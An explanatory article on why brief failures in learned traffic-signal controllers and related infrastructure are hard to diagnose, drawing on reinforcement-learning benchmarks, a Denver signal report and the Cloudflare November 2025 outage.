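# Brief failures in infrastructure run by learned controllers, and why their causes are hard to find afterwards

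## How learned controllers run infrastructure, and what counts as a transient failure

Software controls much of the equipment behind roads, buildings and electricity supply by repeatedly reading sensors and choosing an action. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rules for choosing the action. A learned controller instead uses a mathematical function fitted to data or simulated experience. Engineers have built learned controllers for traffic signals, data centre cooling and, in simulation, power grids. Like any control software, these controllers can fail. Some of their failures are transient, meaning that the service goes wrong for a few seconds or minutes and then recovers without repair, so anyone who investigates afterwards finds a working system.

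The causes of brief failures can be hard to find in ordinary traffic signals too. In July 2026, witnesses in Denver reported that the signal at Santa Fe Drive and Mississippi Avenue had turned green in every direction at once. Jill Gallegos, who uses the intersection regularly, told the television station Denver7 that she saw the lights go from what looked like red on all sides to green on all sides on 25 July, and on other days that week. She called the city's 311 line to warn that there could be a crash. After Denver7 contacted the city's transport department, a spokesperson said the controller log showed a possible voltage issue on 27 July. The spokesperson said the department had not seen or heard of any problem since and that the signal was working correctly. Some residents in a neighbourhood Facebook group disagreed, and reported trouble as recently as the weekend before the story ran.

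Denver7's report doesn't link this signal to AI, but the evidence follows a pattern that will recur: witnesses describe something dangerous, the only log entry that might explain it has a different date, and the equipment now works normally. Nobody has established that the voltage issue and the all-green display were the same event. If the intersection had a learned controller, an investigator would face the same difficulties and have one more possible cause to consider.

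### One cycle of an ordinary signal

When a car approaches a traffic signal, it is sensed by a detector, which may be a loop of wire in the road, a camera or a radar unit. The detector sends its readings to the controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet. The controller gives green to one phase at a time. A phase is a set of movements that can run together, such as both directions of the main road. British engineers call this a stage.

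Suppose the main road has green and a car arrives on the side road. The controller registers the car but cannot switch at once, because each green must last a minimum time. After that, a typical rule keeps the main road green until its detectors show a gap in traffic or the green reaches a maximum length. The main road then gets yellow for a few seconds, followed by all-red, a short interval when every direction has red so that the last vehicles can clear the junction. The side road gets green, and the process repeats. A separate device in the cabinet, the conflict monitor, forces the signals to flash if it detects a forbidden combination, such as green for two crossing streets.

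Engineers call this scheme of detectors and fixed rules actuated control. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of signal control by reinforcement learning, distinguishes it from fixed-time control, which repeats plans computed from past traffic data, and adaptive control, which sets the timings using prediction and optimisation algorithms. Fixed-time control is old but still in use. Of the 578 signalled intersections overseen by Bangkok's city administration, 433 used it in February 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic*.

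### Where the policy sits

A learned controller keeps most of this machinery but replaces the part that chooses what to do next. The replacement, called the policy, is a function that turns the current input into an action. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy in enough detail to follow a single decision. The policy controls the signals in a simulation of a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, using only data that the site's four camera sensors could supply.

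The policy receives twenty snapshots, taken every 0.6 seconds over the last 12 seconds, of how occupied each detection area on the approach lanes is and which phase is running. A neural network with two hidden layers, of 500 and 1,000 units, uses these to compute one score for the main road and one for the side roads. If the phase already running has the higher score, its green lasts another 0.6 seconds and the calculation repeats. Otherwise, the controller begins the changeover to the other phase.

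The policy therefore only sends requests to the controller, which switches the lamps within its own limits on minimum green, on the clearance time between greens and on which phase may follow which. Installations can differ in how they handle a request that breaks a limit. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing learned signal controllers, in which the simulated controller drops such a request and holds the current phase. The paper's tests of delayed signals use a decision interval (the time between successive choices) of ten seconds, so one dropped request means ten more seconds of the old phase, and a driver at the stop line would notice only a long red.

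In the Manchester design, the policy can extend a green indefinitely, as long as the running phase keeps the higher score. The controller can reach the main-road green only through an intermediate phase for right-turning traffic, so the policy must commit to the change before it has data on the traffic that will be there when the green begins. If the main road's score stays slightly too high while a queue builds on the side road, every light is lawful, and none of the limits that the paper lists would end the green. Holding the green is then a legal but wrong action, meaning one that breaks no safety rule but is still a bad choice.

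### Training by trial and error

The Manchester policy for when to switch came from reinforcement learning, not from a rule someone wrote. In this method, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. It has to make a very large number of choices, and most of the early ones are poor, so training takes place in a traffic simulator.

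Cabrejas Egea and colleagues calibrated their simulator with three and a half months of flow and journey-time data from the site. Each training episode covered half an hour of simulated traffic. The first episodes had light traffic, and later ones pushed the junction to saturation and past it. The network started with random parameters. At each decision the software usually took the action with the higher score and now and then a random one, so as to find out what the alternative would have brought. It stored the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. It then nudged the network so that the score of the chosen action moved towards a target:

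y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the network's score for taking action a′ in that state. An action gets a high score if it brings an immediate reward or leads to a state with good options. The scores in the target come from a periodically refreshed copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At Manchester it was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. When each decision extends the green, ten decisions cover only six seconds.

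The choice of reward greatly affected how long vehicles waited. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained the same network on a dozen rewards, ten times each, and kept the best run for each reward. At the heaviest demand, 2,400 vehicles an hour, vehicles waited an average of 14.3 seconds under the policy rewarded for average speed (adjusted for demand) and 29.2 seconds under the one rewarded for reducing waiting time since the last action. An engineer reading the two formulas would probably have thought both sensible, and might well have guessed wrong about which would produce shorter waits.

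It is also hard to say why a trained policy made a particular choice. With an actuated controller, an engineer can point to the rule that ended a green light. The Manchester network has half a million fitted weights between its two hidden layers alone, and all of them can contribute to each score.

### What "AI signal" can mean

Vendors and cities use the phrase "learned controller" for products that have little in common, and a brief failure would start in a different place in each.

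Some traffic signal systems use machine learning only to interpret camera video. A neural network recognises cars, cyclists and pedestrians and passes the counts to conventional control logic, which can still follow hand-written rules to decide when a light turns green. VivaCity's *Smart Signal Control*, which the British sensor company offers on a UK government marketplace, fits this description. The company presents it as AI sensor integration for existing urban traffic control systems.

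Others are optimisers, which compute a timing afresh from a model of the traffic. In August 2025 an AI-based controller went into service at the busiest intersection in Marin County, California. It tracks road users in three dimensions, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and selects the most effective timing from a set of allowable plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The department credits it with cutting time spent at the intersection by about 30 percent, and does not describe a policy learned by trial and error. Optimisers are much older than the current use of the word AI. SCOOT, which adjusts signal timings across a region of junctions in many British cities, dates from the 1980s.

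Learned policies like Manchester's are the last and smallest group. A trial in Cambridge showed that detectors and control methods can be chosen separately, so a city could buy cameras without changing its control logic. According to VivaCity, the trial compared wire loops with camera sensors as detectors, and separately compared three established control methods with the company's own optimiser.

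Public announcements often leave out which of these a city has bought. Bangkok's 74 newest signals use cameras and "intelligent processing" to lengthen or shorten green lights. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) describes technology that adjusts signal patterns to current demand. According to its vendor, the platform in Cities Today's *Tucson cuts congestion by 46 percent with AI* "predicts road scenarios". Any of these three systems could contain a learned policy, but the descriptions are not evidence that any of them does.

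### What is deployed in 2026

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, reinforcement-learning traffic-signal controllers had never been deployed. In 2020, however, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues had written that their research had "since been deployed to manage real traffic". Both statements were probably made in good faith. Chen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for reviews of the field and followed the citations. That kind of search could easily miss the earlier Manchester claim, which is half a sentence in the introduction to a simulation paper and gives no dates or field results. The fuller account appeared in the trade press.

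*Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company's own 2021 article in Highways News, describes a reinforcement-learning system that controlled three neighbouring junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020. The system then moved on to five junctions, all under a single policy, along a corridor on the border of Manchester and Salford. At another site, Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, it controlled the lights from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring, and automatic alerts told staff about system or performance problems. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public partner in the later Cambridge work, reports that the Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years.

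So the 2022 statement was too strong if a trial on live traffic counts as deployment, though it may have been right if deployment means permanent service. VivaCity has said that its trials cut journey times through a junction by 23 percent on average, but Connecting Cambridgeshire attributes that figure to one junction in Salford in 2021. At that stage the company had said only that it would try to arrange an independent evaluation. The Cambridge trial cut journey times by 1 percent and, where the system gave pedestrians priority, cut their waiting time by 30 percent. The company's chief executive described journey times for motor traffic as similar to those under a well-tuned conventional system. VivaCity dates the Cambridge trial to 2020–2022, and it is unclear whether any of the British junctions still runs under a learned policy.

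The boldest claim of current use comes from China. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model with three billion parameters that chooses signal phases. It reports that the model manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day, and that it has shortened queues by over 5 percent and halved operator workload. The version published in July at a major computational linguistics conference repeats the claim (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The abstract doesn't name the city or give the number of junctions, and some of the researchers work for a company, PCITECH. The paper also states that field deployment of reinforcement-learning controllers "remains rare" and that working systems still depend on rules and a good deal of human oversight.

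Other work from 2026 fits that second statement better than the first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11 to 32 percent less delay than a well-tuned actuated controller, in simulation, and lists problems that remain before such systems are ready for the field. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) simulates a single isolated intersection. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a larger simulation, of a Toronto avenue. In September Al Rafi and colleagues still called real-world deployment challenging. Their benchmark tests a policy outside the simulator it was trained in, but uses a second simulator as the "real world". Even there, performance fell under each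 of the four kinds of mismatch they introduced: sensing, the execution of actions, traffic behaviour and the objective.

Fang and Sadeh write in the introduction to *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, a report for a US government programme, that learned policies "are not widely deployed in the field". A few have run live traffic signals, though the evidence for this is mostly their developers' own accounts. Evidence about how they fail therefore has to come largely from simulation and from other systems that share some of their parts.

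### Data centres and power grids

Data centre cooling is an example with a longer operating history. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that software was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the software collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software picked the combination with the lowest predicted use within a set of safety constraints, and the local control system checked the choice before acting on it. Strictly speaking, this is an optimiser built around learned predictions, but a bad prediction can still produce a bad action.

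Much of the public research on learned control of power grids is done in simulation. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs try to keep a simulated grid within its limits by reconfiguring substations and adjusting generation. Even a brief mistake on a power grid can be serious, because when an overloaded line disconnects, its flow moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

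### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, which causes confusion when they discuss brief failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or suspected cause of an error. For example, cracked insulation on a traffic detector's cable is a fault. It has no effect on a dry day, but on a wet day it makes the controller store a vehicle that does not exist, and that stored value is an error. If the controller then stops traffic on the main road for an empty side street, that is a failure.

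Avizienis and co-authors call a fault permanent if it stays present and transient if it is present for a limited time, as a voltage dip is. They use "intermittent" for both transient physical faults and design faults that nobody can trigger at will, because the two look the same from outside. In maintenance work, an intermittent fault usually means a lasting defect that causes failures only now and then, and this narrower sense is more useful for signals. A transient failure is one that ends without repair, whether its cause is a disturbance that has gone for good or a defect that is still in the cabinet.

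The difference has practical consequences in Denver. If the witnesses are right, the failure was the all-green display. A single voltage disturbance on 27 July would be a transient fault, and the city could reasonably close the matter. But Gallegos reported the display on several days, the first of them before the logged event. This suggests a lasting fault, perhaps a poor connection, though no public evidence settles it. With either kind of fault, the signal could work on the day of the inspection.

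With a learned policy, the same ambiguity appears in software. After training, the policy's weights stay fixed unless someone updates them. If training left the policy with a poor response to some rare traffic pattern, that weakness is a permanent fault, but it causes a failure only while the pattern lasts. Once the traffic changes, the policy works well again, and to an observer at the roadside the failure looks exactly like a passing glitch.

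Legal but wrong actions are even harder to fit to the definitions, because somebody has to say what correct service would have been. Avizienis and co-authors recognize that a system can fail either by violating its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A green light that holds for three minutes while a side road waits may satisfy every written requirement. Most of the drivers on the side road would call it a failure, but it does not violate the controller's safety limits.

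## How a moment of bad input becomes a bad decision

For each decision in learned signal control, the policy receives detector data and sends a request to the signal controller, which may or may not carry it out.

A brief disturbance can enter this chain at several points. A detector can drop out or miscount, so the readings no longer match the traffic. When the policy gives two actions almost the same score, a very small error in the readings is enough to change which one it chooses. The request can reach the signals late, or never. Traffic can also enter a state that training hardly covered, and the policy may then choose badly even if every reading is correct.

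### One second without a detector

An invented example shows how a very short fault can have a much longer effect. A simple rule stands in for the neural network. It gives each direction a score:

score = vehicles queued + 0.1 × seconds waited

The waiting time is that of the vehicle that has queued longest. North-south has had green for the ten-second minimum and still has 14 vehicles queued, because new ones arrive as fast as others leave. Its longest wait is 20 seconds, so it scores 14 + 2 = 16.0. East-west has 9 vehicles and a longest wait of 60 seconds, so it scores 9 + 6 = 15.0, and the controller should stay with north-south.

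At this moment the detector on one north-south lane drops out for a second and reports no vehicles, so the north-south count falls from 14 to 7. North-south now scores 7 + 2 = 9, well below east-west, and the controller starts the changeover.

A second later the detector works again and north-south is back at 16.0, but the controller can't return it to green immediately. It has to finish 5 seconds of yellow and all-red, give east-west its minimum green of 10 seconds, and then spend another 5 seconds on clearance. The one-second fault therefore interrupts north-south traffic for about 20 seconds, half of which is clearance time, when hardly anyone moves in either direction.

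Every light in this sequence is lawful, and the sequence would look reasonable afterwards. East-west's waiting time adds a tenth of a point to its score each second, so without the fault its score would have caught up with north-south's about ten seconds later. The dropout brought forward by ten seconds a change that was due anyway. The drivers who would have crossed in those ten seconds have to wait 20 seconds, and a list of the greens would show only a change that came slightly early.

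The chance that a one-second dropout does any harm depends on how often the policy takes a reading. A dropout at a random moment coincides with a reading about one time in ten if the policy takes one every ten seconds, and nearly always if it takes one every second. The Manchester policy instead uses a history of twenty snapshots taken 0.6 seconds apart. A one-second dropout would spoil only one or two of them, but each spoiled snapshot stays in the input for twenty decisions, until it is 12 seconds old. Whether that is better or worse than one badly wrong reading depends on the fitted weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them.

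The dropout in the example did harm because the detector reported zero, which is also what it reports for an empty lane. The software might have caught a blank or an error code. Al Rafi and colleagues cite output stuck at zero as a standard type of sensor fault, and they model detector failure that way. They also cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors, in which a quarter reported no data at all and the rest were missing 29 percent of their measurements on average. Freeway loops aren't detectors at traffic signals, but missing readings are evidently common in roadside equipment, and training a policy only on perfect simulated readings gives it no examples of them.

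### What happens when detectors stay broken

Sim2Signal, a benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, contains the most detailed measurements of this. It has ten simulated road networks, each with between one and 16 signals, built from five real places in the United States, Germany and China. Policies are trained in one simulator and tested in a second, which stands in for the real world and which the researchers disturb in 33 different ways. They first match the second simulator to the first so that, with no disturbance, the same policy's travel times in the two differ by at most about 19 seconds. A much larger increase in travel time must therefore come mainly from the disturbance.

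Each lane's detector fails with a set probability and then reports zero. The table gives average travel times in seconds at two single junctions in Arizona, one in Tempe and one in Bullhead City. DQN is a policy trained with a score target like Manchester's. PressLight is also a learned policy and is built around "pressure", the difference between the queues before and after the junction. Max pressure is a hand-written rule that always serves the phase with the highest pressure. Fixed timing doesn't use detectors, so their failure can't affect it.

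| Junction and controller | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, PressLight | 172 | 169 | 236 | 425 |
| Tempe, DQN | 154 | 154 | 155 | 370 |
| Tempe, max pressure | 273 | 269 | 401 | 504 |
| Tempe, fixed timing | 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, PressLight | 211 | 211 | 211 | 222 |
| Bullhead City, DQN | 168 | 168 | 2,499 | 2,499 |
| Bullhead City, max pressure | 256 | 256 | 972 | 985 |
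| Bullhead City, fixed timing | 183 | 183 | 183 | 183 |

With working detectors, PressLight takes 159 seconds at Tempe. It is still faster than fixed timing, which doesn't respond to traffic, when a few detectors fail, but it becomes slower somewhere between 20 and 50 percent detector failure. At 70 percent, it takes more than twice as long as fixed timing.

The table doesn't really show that learned policies are fragile. At Tempe, the hand-written rule does worse than both learned policies at every failure rate. At Bullhead City, PressLight takes 129 seconds with working detectors and 211 once 5 percent fail, but higher failure rates add very little. DQN stays at 168 seconds with up to 20 percent failed, but does much worse at 50 percent. The outcome depends on which lanes lose their detectors and how the particular policy responds, neither of which can be determined from the failure rate.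 That is probably also why PressLight's time at Tempe falls slightly between 5 and 20 percent. Each figure comes from a single run with one random seed, so small differences mean little.

A more serious limitation is that these figures measure only sustained detector loss. At the start of each run, the benchmark selects which detectors fail, and they stay broken for the whole simulated hour. A one-second dropout could do far less damage than these figures suggest, but a policy that handles a permanently failed detector might still react badly to one that cuts in and out.

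Of the sensing faults in the benchmark, short detector coverage did the most harm and outright detector failure the least. At Tempe, DQN's travel time rose from 189 seconds when detectors covered 50 metres of lane to 665 seconds when they covered 20 metres, even though every detector was still working. Twenty metres of lane holds three or four cars, so a queue of four and a queue of thirty produce almost the same count. Max pressure stayed at 149 seconds throughout at this junction, though it got much worse at some others.

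It also matters which sensors are lost together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou and hid the readings from whole sides of each junction. In one Jinan dataset, the average travel time under a learned controller called Advanced-CoLight was 343 seconds with the western readings hidden, still better than the 428 seconds under fixed timing. It rose to 699 seconds when the eastern readings were hidden too. This is probably because east and west share a green light. With one side hidden, readings from the other can still lead the controller to serve that road, but with both hidden the road appears empty.

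MDRC, the system that Li and colleagues propose, leaves the policy unchanged and tries to repair the readings before the policy uses them. It fills in missing values using the sensors that still work and recent readings. On a Hangzhou dataset with two sides hidden, it cut Advanced-CoLight's travel time from 499 to 352 seconds. In the Jinan case above, travel time with MDRC was 649 seconds, worse than the 539 seconds with RobustLight, an earlier method from 2025. Li and colleagues report that MDRC's travel times averaged 12.75 percent lower than RobustLight's across their sensor-loss tests, but individual results varied widely.

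The repair begins only after a separate monitor flags a fault. The researchers tested what happens when that monitor misses some of the dead channels. In a Jinan simulation with half the readings missing, average travel time was 704 seconds with no repair, 485 when the monitor caught about 60 percent of the missing channels, and 386 when it caught 80 percent. They assumed the monitor never raised a false alarm. This setup is reasonable for studying a detector that has been dead for an hour, but a one-second dropout gives the monitor perhaps one reading to judge, and the controller may already have made its decision by the time the monitor reacts.

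Another approach, called domain randomization, is to corrupt the readings at random during training so that the policy gets used to bad input. This does not reliably work. At Tempe, when each detector had a 50 percent chance of failing, the DQN policy trained without corrupted readings took 155 seconds and the one trained with them took 485. The training had included failure rates of only 10 to 30 percent, which may explain part of the difference, but the policy trained on corrupted readings was also slower at 20 percent.

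### When two choices score almost the same

In the invented example, the dropout hid seven vehicles, but hiding two would have been enough to reverse the decision because north-south led by only one point. Two falsely detected vehicles on the east-west road would have had the same effect. If only one vehicle had been missing, the scores would have tied at 15.0, and the outcome would have depended on how the code handled ties.

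The policy chooses the option with the higher score, however small the lead, and the signal controller usually receives only the choice. A lead of 0.1 therefore produces the same green light as a lead of 10. Small errors in the readings leave most decisions unchanged but reverse a few where the scores are close. Someone who tests the policy with slightly wrong readings and finds that 99 choices in 100 stay the same has learned little about how bad the changed choice is.

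The closest thing to this in Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark is probably their noise tests, which added random errors to the readings of otherwise working detectors. At the Bullhead City junction, travel time under DQN was 127 seconds with clean readings, 369 seconds when the errors had a standard deviation of 3, and 1,107 seconds when it was 5. Under the max pressure rule, with the same noise, it was 144 and 130 seconds, so the learned policy was the weak part here. At a junction in Cologne, the same kind of policy went from 55 seconds to 56. The results show that errors of the same size can greatly increase travel time at one junction and barely change it at another. Travel times can't show how many of the swapped choices were near ties, and the researchers didn't set out to count them.

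Such errors can do about as much damage when they are random as when an attacker chooses them. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who could change each reading by at most 3.5 and picked the change that most altered the policy's output. Under this attack, Advanced-CoLight's travel time in a Jinan dataset was 455 seconds. With random errors of the same maximum size, it was 483 seconds and varied much more between runs.

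Near ties can also occur before data reaches the policy, in the software that interprets camera or radar data. If an object looks almost equally like a cyclist and a car, its label can change from one frame to the next. In the best-documented case, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe at night in March 2018 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new object although she was crossing steadily. The changing labels were one of several contributing factors, and the board gave the safety driver's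 failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

This case is old and the system was a prototype, but the same problem could affect any signal that measures waiting time by tracking individual road users. Suppose a lone cyclist waits on the side road and the camera software loses track of her every ten seconds. Under the rule in the example, she counts as one vehicle and her waiting time never gets beyond ten seconds, so her score never exceeds 1 + 1 = 2.0. Each tracking error lasts a single frame, but together they could keep her at a red light for as long as the main road stays busy, even though a count of vehicles would be correct throughout.

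### Requests that arrive late or not at all

The most damaging disturbance in Sim2Signal was the delay between the policy's request and the change of the lights. Al Rafi and colleagues based it on countdown signals, which can start a new phase only after the countdown ends. The policy chooses every ten seconds, and each choice takes effect 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds later, so two to six choices are waiting to take effect at any time.

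The policy chooses for the traffic it has just measured, but the traffic has changed by the time the choice takes effect. In the invented example, keeping north-south green was the right choice when the policy made it. Suppose that the choice takes effect 20 seconds later, that no new vehicles arrive and that one north-south vehicle leaves every two seconds. Only four are then left, with a score of at most 4 + 4 = 8.0, while east-west has reached 9 + 8 = 17.0. The controller still carries out the decision, although north-south now scores at least nine points lower than east-west. By then the policy has responded to the rising east-west score by requesting a change, perhaps more than once, but none of those requests has changed the lights yet.

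Delay was also the disturbance that the remedies handled best. The successful methods predict the traffic at the time the choice will take effect, and choose for that. Training the policy under a delay but letting it act on current readings helped much less. The predictive methods all assumed a delay of 20 seconds, and still removed most of the loss when the real delays were as long as 60 seconds. But the delay was constant within each run. A network link that stalls once for a few seconds would be a different problem, because the policy would either plan for a delay that is usually absent or fail to plan for the stall when it happens.

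In the benchmark, losing a request altogether did little harm compared with receiving it late. At the four networks in Arizona for which they had real signal plans, the researchers made the controller reject changes that the plans forbid. Some settings ruled out roughly 43 percent of all changes, yet the resulting losses were among the smallest of any disturbance. One probable explanation is that after a dropped request the policy can choose again ten seconds later using new readings, whereas a delayed request makes the junction act on old ones. Losses fell further when an action mask blocked forbidden choices before the policy made its selection.

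In real equipment, a request to change a traffic light passes through several machines before the light changes. Li and colleagues built such a chain at an intersection in an unnamed city. Four roadside radars detect vehicles, and a small industrial computer by the road turns the detections into counts of moving and waiting vehicles in each lane. It sends these counts by optical fibre to a server, where the control software chooses a phase. The server sends the choice back to the roadside computer, which checks it against the permitted phases and timings, then passes it to a commercial signal controller that applies its own limits.

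The researchers ran this system for 9.16 hours and logged 32,389 control cycles. A decision was available in 99.79 percent of them, and no recommendation fell outside the signal plan. This is a good result for a prototype, but it leaves about 68 cycles without a decision. Li and colleagues don't explain what caused these gaps or describe what the signals did in the meantime. A radar might have sent no data, the server might have been slow, or the connection might have dropped. Drivers wouldn't notice 68 separate gaps of a second each, but 68 in a row would leave the junction without a fresh decision for more than a minute.

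The log contains about 590 fewer cycles than expected. The system was supposed to run once a second, which would give nearly 33,000 cycles over 9.16 hours. Each cycle may have taken slightly longer than a second, or the system may have paused without producing cycles, in which case the pauses don't count against the 99.79 percent availability figure. That figure would then leave out the faults that are hardest to investigate, because the system recorded nothing during them.

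Ordinary slowness is unlikely to have caused the gaps. Li and colleagues estimate that all the computing takes about 38 milliseconds, less than a twentieth of the one-second cycle. But that figure is the sum of two separate measurements, about 28 milliseconds for MDRC's repair of the readings and about 10 for the existing control path. The long run tested the path from the radars to the signal controller, so it doesn't show how often the repair step would have finished on time if it had run in every cycle.

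### Traffic that training hardly covered

In the remaining case, no device is faulty. A neural network produces scores for any readings it receives, even readings unlike any in its training, and the scores don't indicate whether they are reliable. Thousands of rewards have pushed the scores towards sensible values in the range that training covered well, but outside that range the fitted function can produce arbitrary scores.

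*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tests how much this matters at an invented four-way junction in a simulator. It varies the origin-destination pattern, the number of vehicles travelling from each entrance to each exit. A policy trained on a single pattern did well on new patterns that resembled it but worse on very different ones. A policy trained on varied patterns beat a well-tuned actuated controller even on patterns very unlike those it had trained on.

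This result is encouraging because it suggests that much of the problem lies in the choice of training traffic and can therefore be fixed, although checking later what a policy was trained on is a separate difficulty. The evidence is limited, though, because the simulated junction has no right turns and the researchers, with no real site to match, left the simulator's standard driver behaviour uncalibrated. Varied training can also only include traffic that somebody thought of or that a random generator happened to produce, which probably leaves out events such as a burst pipe closing two lanes at five in the afternoon.

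An unusual situation can also produce normal readings, as it can for the policy in that study. Its input consists of the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current green has lasted, but not how long vehicles have waited. A car that arrived two seconds ago and one that has stood at the line for four minutes can therefore produce identical input. The training reward penalised delay, which generally discourages long waits, but the policy has no direct way to detect one that happens anyway.

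Weather can have a similar effect. In Sim2Signal's snow setting, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, compared with 2.6 in the original simulation, and leave longer gaps. The detector still counts ten queued cars as ten, but they need much more green time to get through. Al Rafi and colleagues found that changes in driving behaviour reduced performance less than delayed requests did, but more than dropped ones. Their policies faced the new conditions for the entire hour, whereas a sudden shower in a real city might pass in ten minutes and leave no trace in the detector data except queues that cleared unusually slowly.

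A bad decision can also create the unfamiliar state, so the failure can continue after the fault has ended. Suppose a busy road loses 20 seconds of green because of a dropout. Its queue grows longer than was common in training, the scores become less reliable, and the next choice is more likely to be wrong, even though every detector is now working.

Something like this may have happened at the Bullhead City junction. When the readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 5, only 419 vehicles completed their trips in the simulated hour under the untreated DQN policy. With the same level of noise, the best of the policies retrained to cope with corrupted readings got 1,369 through, so the junction could handle far more traffic. Queues that built up and never cleared are a more plausible explanation than a few poor choices an hour, which would hardly cut traffic by two thirds. The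 benchmark keeps the noise on until the end of the hour, so it can't show whether the junction would have recovered by itself. Testing that would require switching the noise off after a few seconds and watching the queues.

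## Failures that start in the software and hardware around the model

A policy is only one part of a learned controller. Other software delivers the policy's settings, chooses the machine that runs it and turns its calculations into instructions for a processor, which must do the arithmetic correctly. If any of these steps fails briefly, the controller can make a bad decision even though training went well and every detector works.

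The best-documented cases come from an internet company, an AI company, an electricity control room and data centres. They are useful because investigators published how each failure appeared and disappeared, what people wrongly suspected and how they found the cause. None of these systems is a learned signal controller, and the control room system involved no machine learning.

### A settings file that alternated between good and bad

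Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail the company's outage of 18 November 2025. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, and a machine-learning model gives every request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated traffic. A feature file lists the traits of a request that the model uses as input. Every five minutes, software rebuilt this file from a database and sent it to every machine in the network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

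At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on that database to improve security. The query that built the feature file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database they should come from. The change made a second, underlying copy of the table visible to the query, which then returned duplicates. The software that routed traffic had memory set aside for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. The new file had more than 200, and the code couldn't handle the resulting error, so the software crashed and visitors got error pages.

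Cloudflare says in one place that the number doubled and in another that it more than doubled. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how the total passed 200.

The outage came and went because engineers were gradually updating a database that ran on many machines, and only the updated machines produced a bad file. If a quarter of the machines had the update and each rebuild used one at random, a run of good files would last 20 minutes on average and a run of bad ones just under seven. With half the machines updated, the network would switch between working and failing about every ten minutes. Once all of them were updated, every file would be bad and the failure would be continuous. Cloudflare hasn't published the real proportions, but its account describes the same progression from fluctuation to steady failure.

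The fluctuation led the staff to wrongly suspect that someone was flooding the network with traffic, because an internal error rarely clears up by itself. A series of large attacks of this kind had taken place shortly before. By coincidence, the company's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down at about the same time. For the first hour and a half, the team concentrated on a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the broken routing software. Meanwhile, the company's debugging tools, which automatically attach extra information to errors, used so much processing power that they slowed traffic further.

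By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and tested an older one, and by 14:30 they had sent it everywhere and most traffic was flowing again. The recovery confirmed that the file had caused the outage, and the faulty query explained why the file was bad. The outage's start time is less certain. Cloudflare gives 11:20 in its summary and 11:28 in its timeline, while ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which uses outside measurements, puts it at about 11:30.

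A city that sends settings to its signals from a central server could have a similar problem, and might find it harder to notice because the lights would keep changing lawfully. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order. If a rebuilt list of detectors contains one lane twice, and the software cuts the list to the expected length instead of crashing, every reading after the duplicate shifts by one place. The policy then treats one lane's queue as another's until the next correct list arrives.

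### Old and new software running together

Some of Cloudflare's customers saw no error pages because the company had not yet moved them from the old version of its routing software to the new one. The new version crashed on the oversized file, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the old version whose rules blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

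For a signal, the false zero would probably be worse than the crash, because a crash is easier to notice, while a zero can pass for a real value, as it does when a detector drops out.

Old and new versions run side by side during any gradual update. Engineers often update gradually so that a bad release affects few users at first, but the same input can then get a different result depending on which machine handles it, which makes a fault look random.

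Suppose a city runs its policy on two servers that share the work, and updates one of them. The new software marks a missing reading with −1, while the old software used 0, as the training data did. The policy has never received a negative count, so its response is unpredictable. A bad decision can now occur when a detector drops out and the updated server handles the reading. If dropouts affect one decision an hour and each server makes half the decisions, the failure appears about once every two hours. Testing the updated server with working detectors wouldn't reveal it. If the engineers roll back the update for another reason, the failure disappears without anyone having found it.

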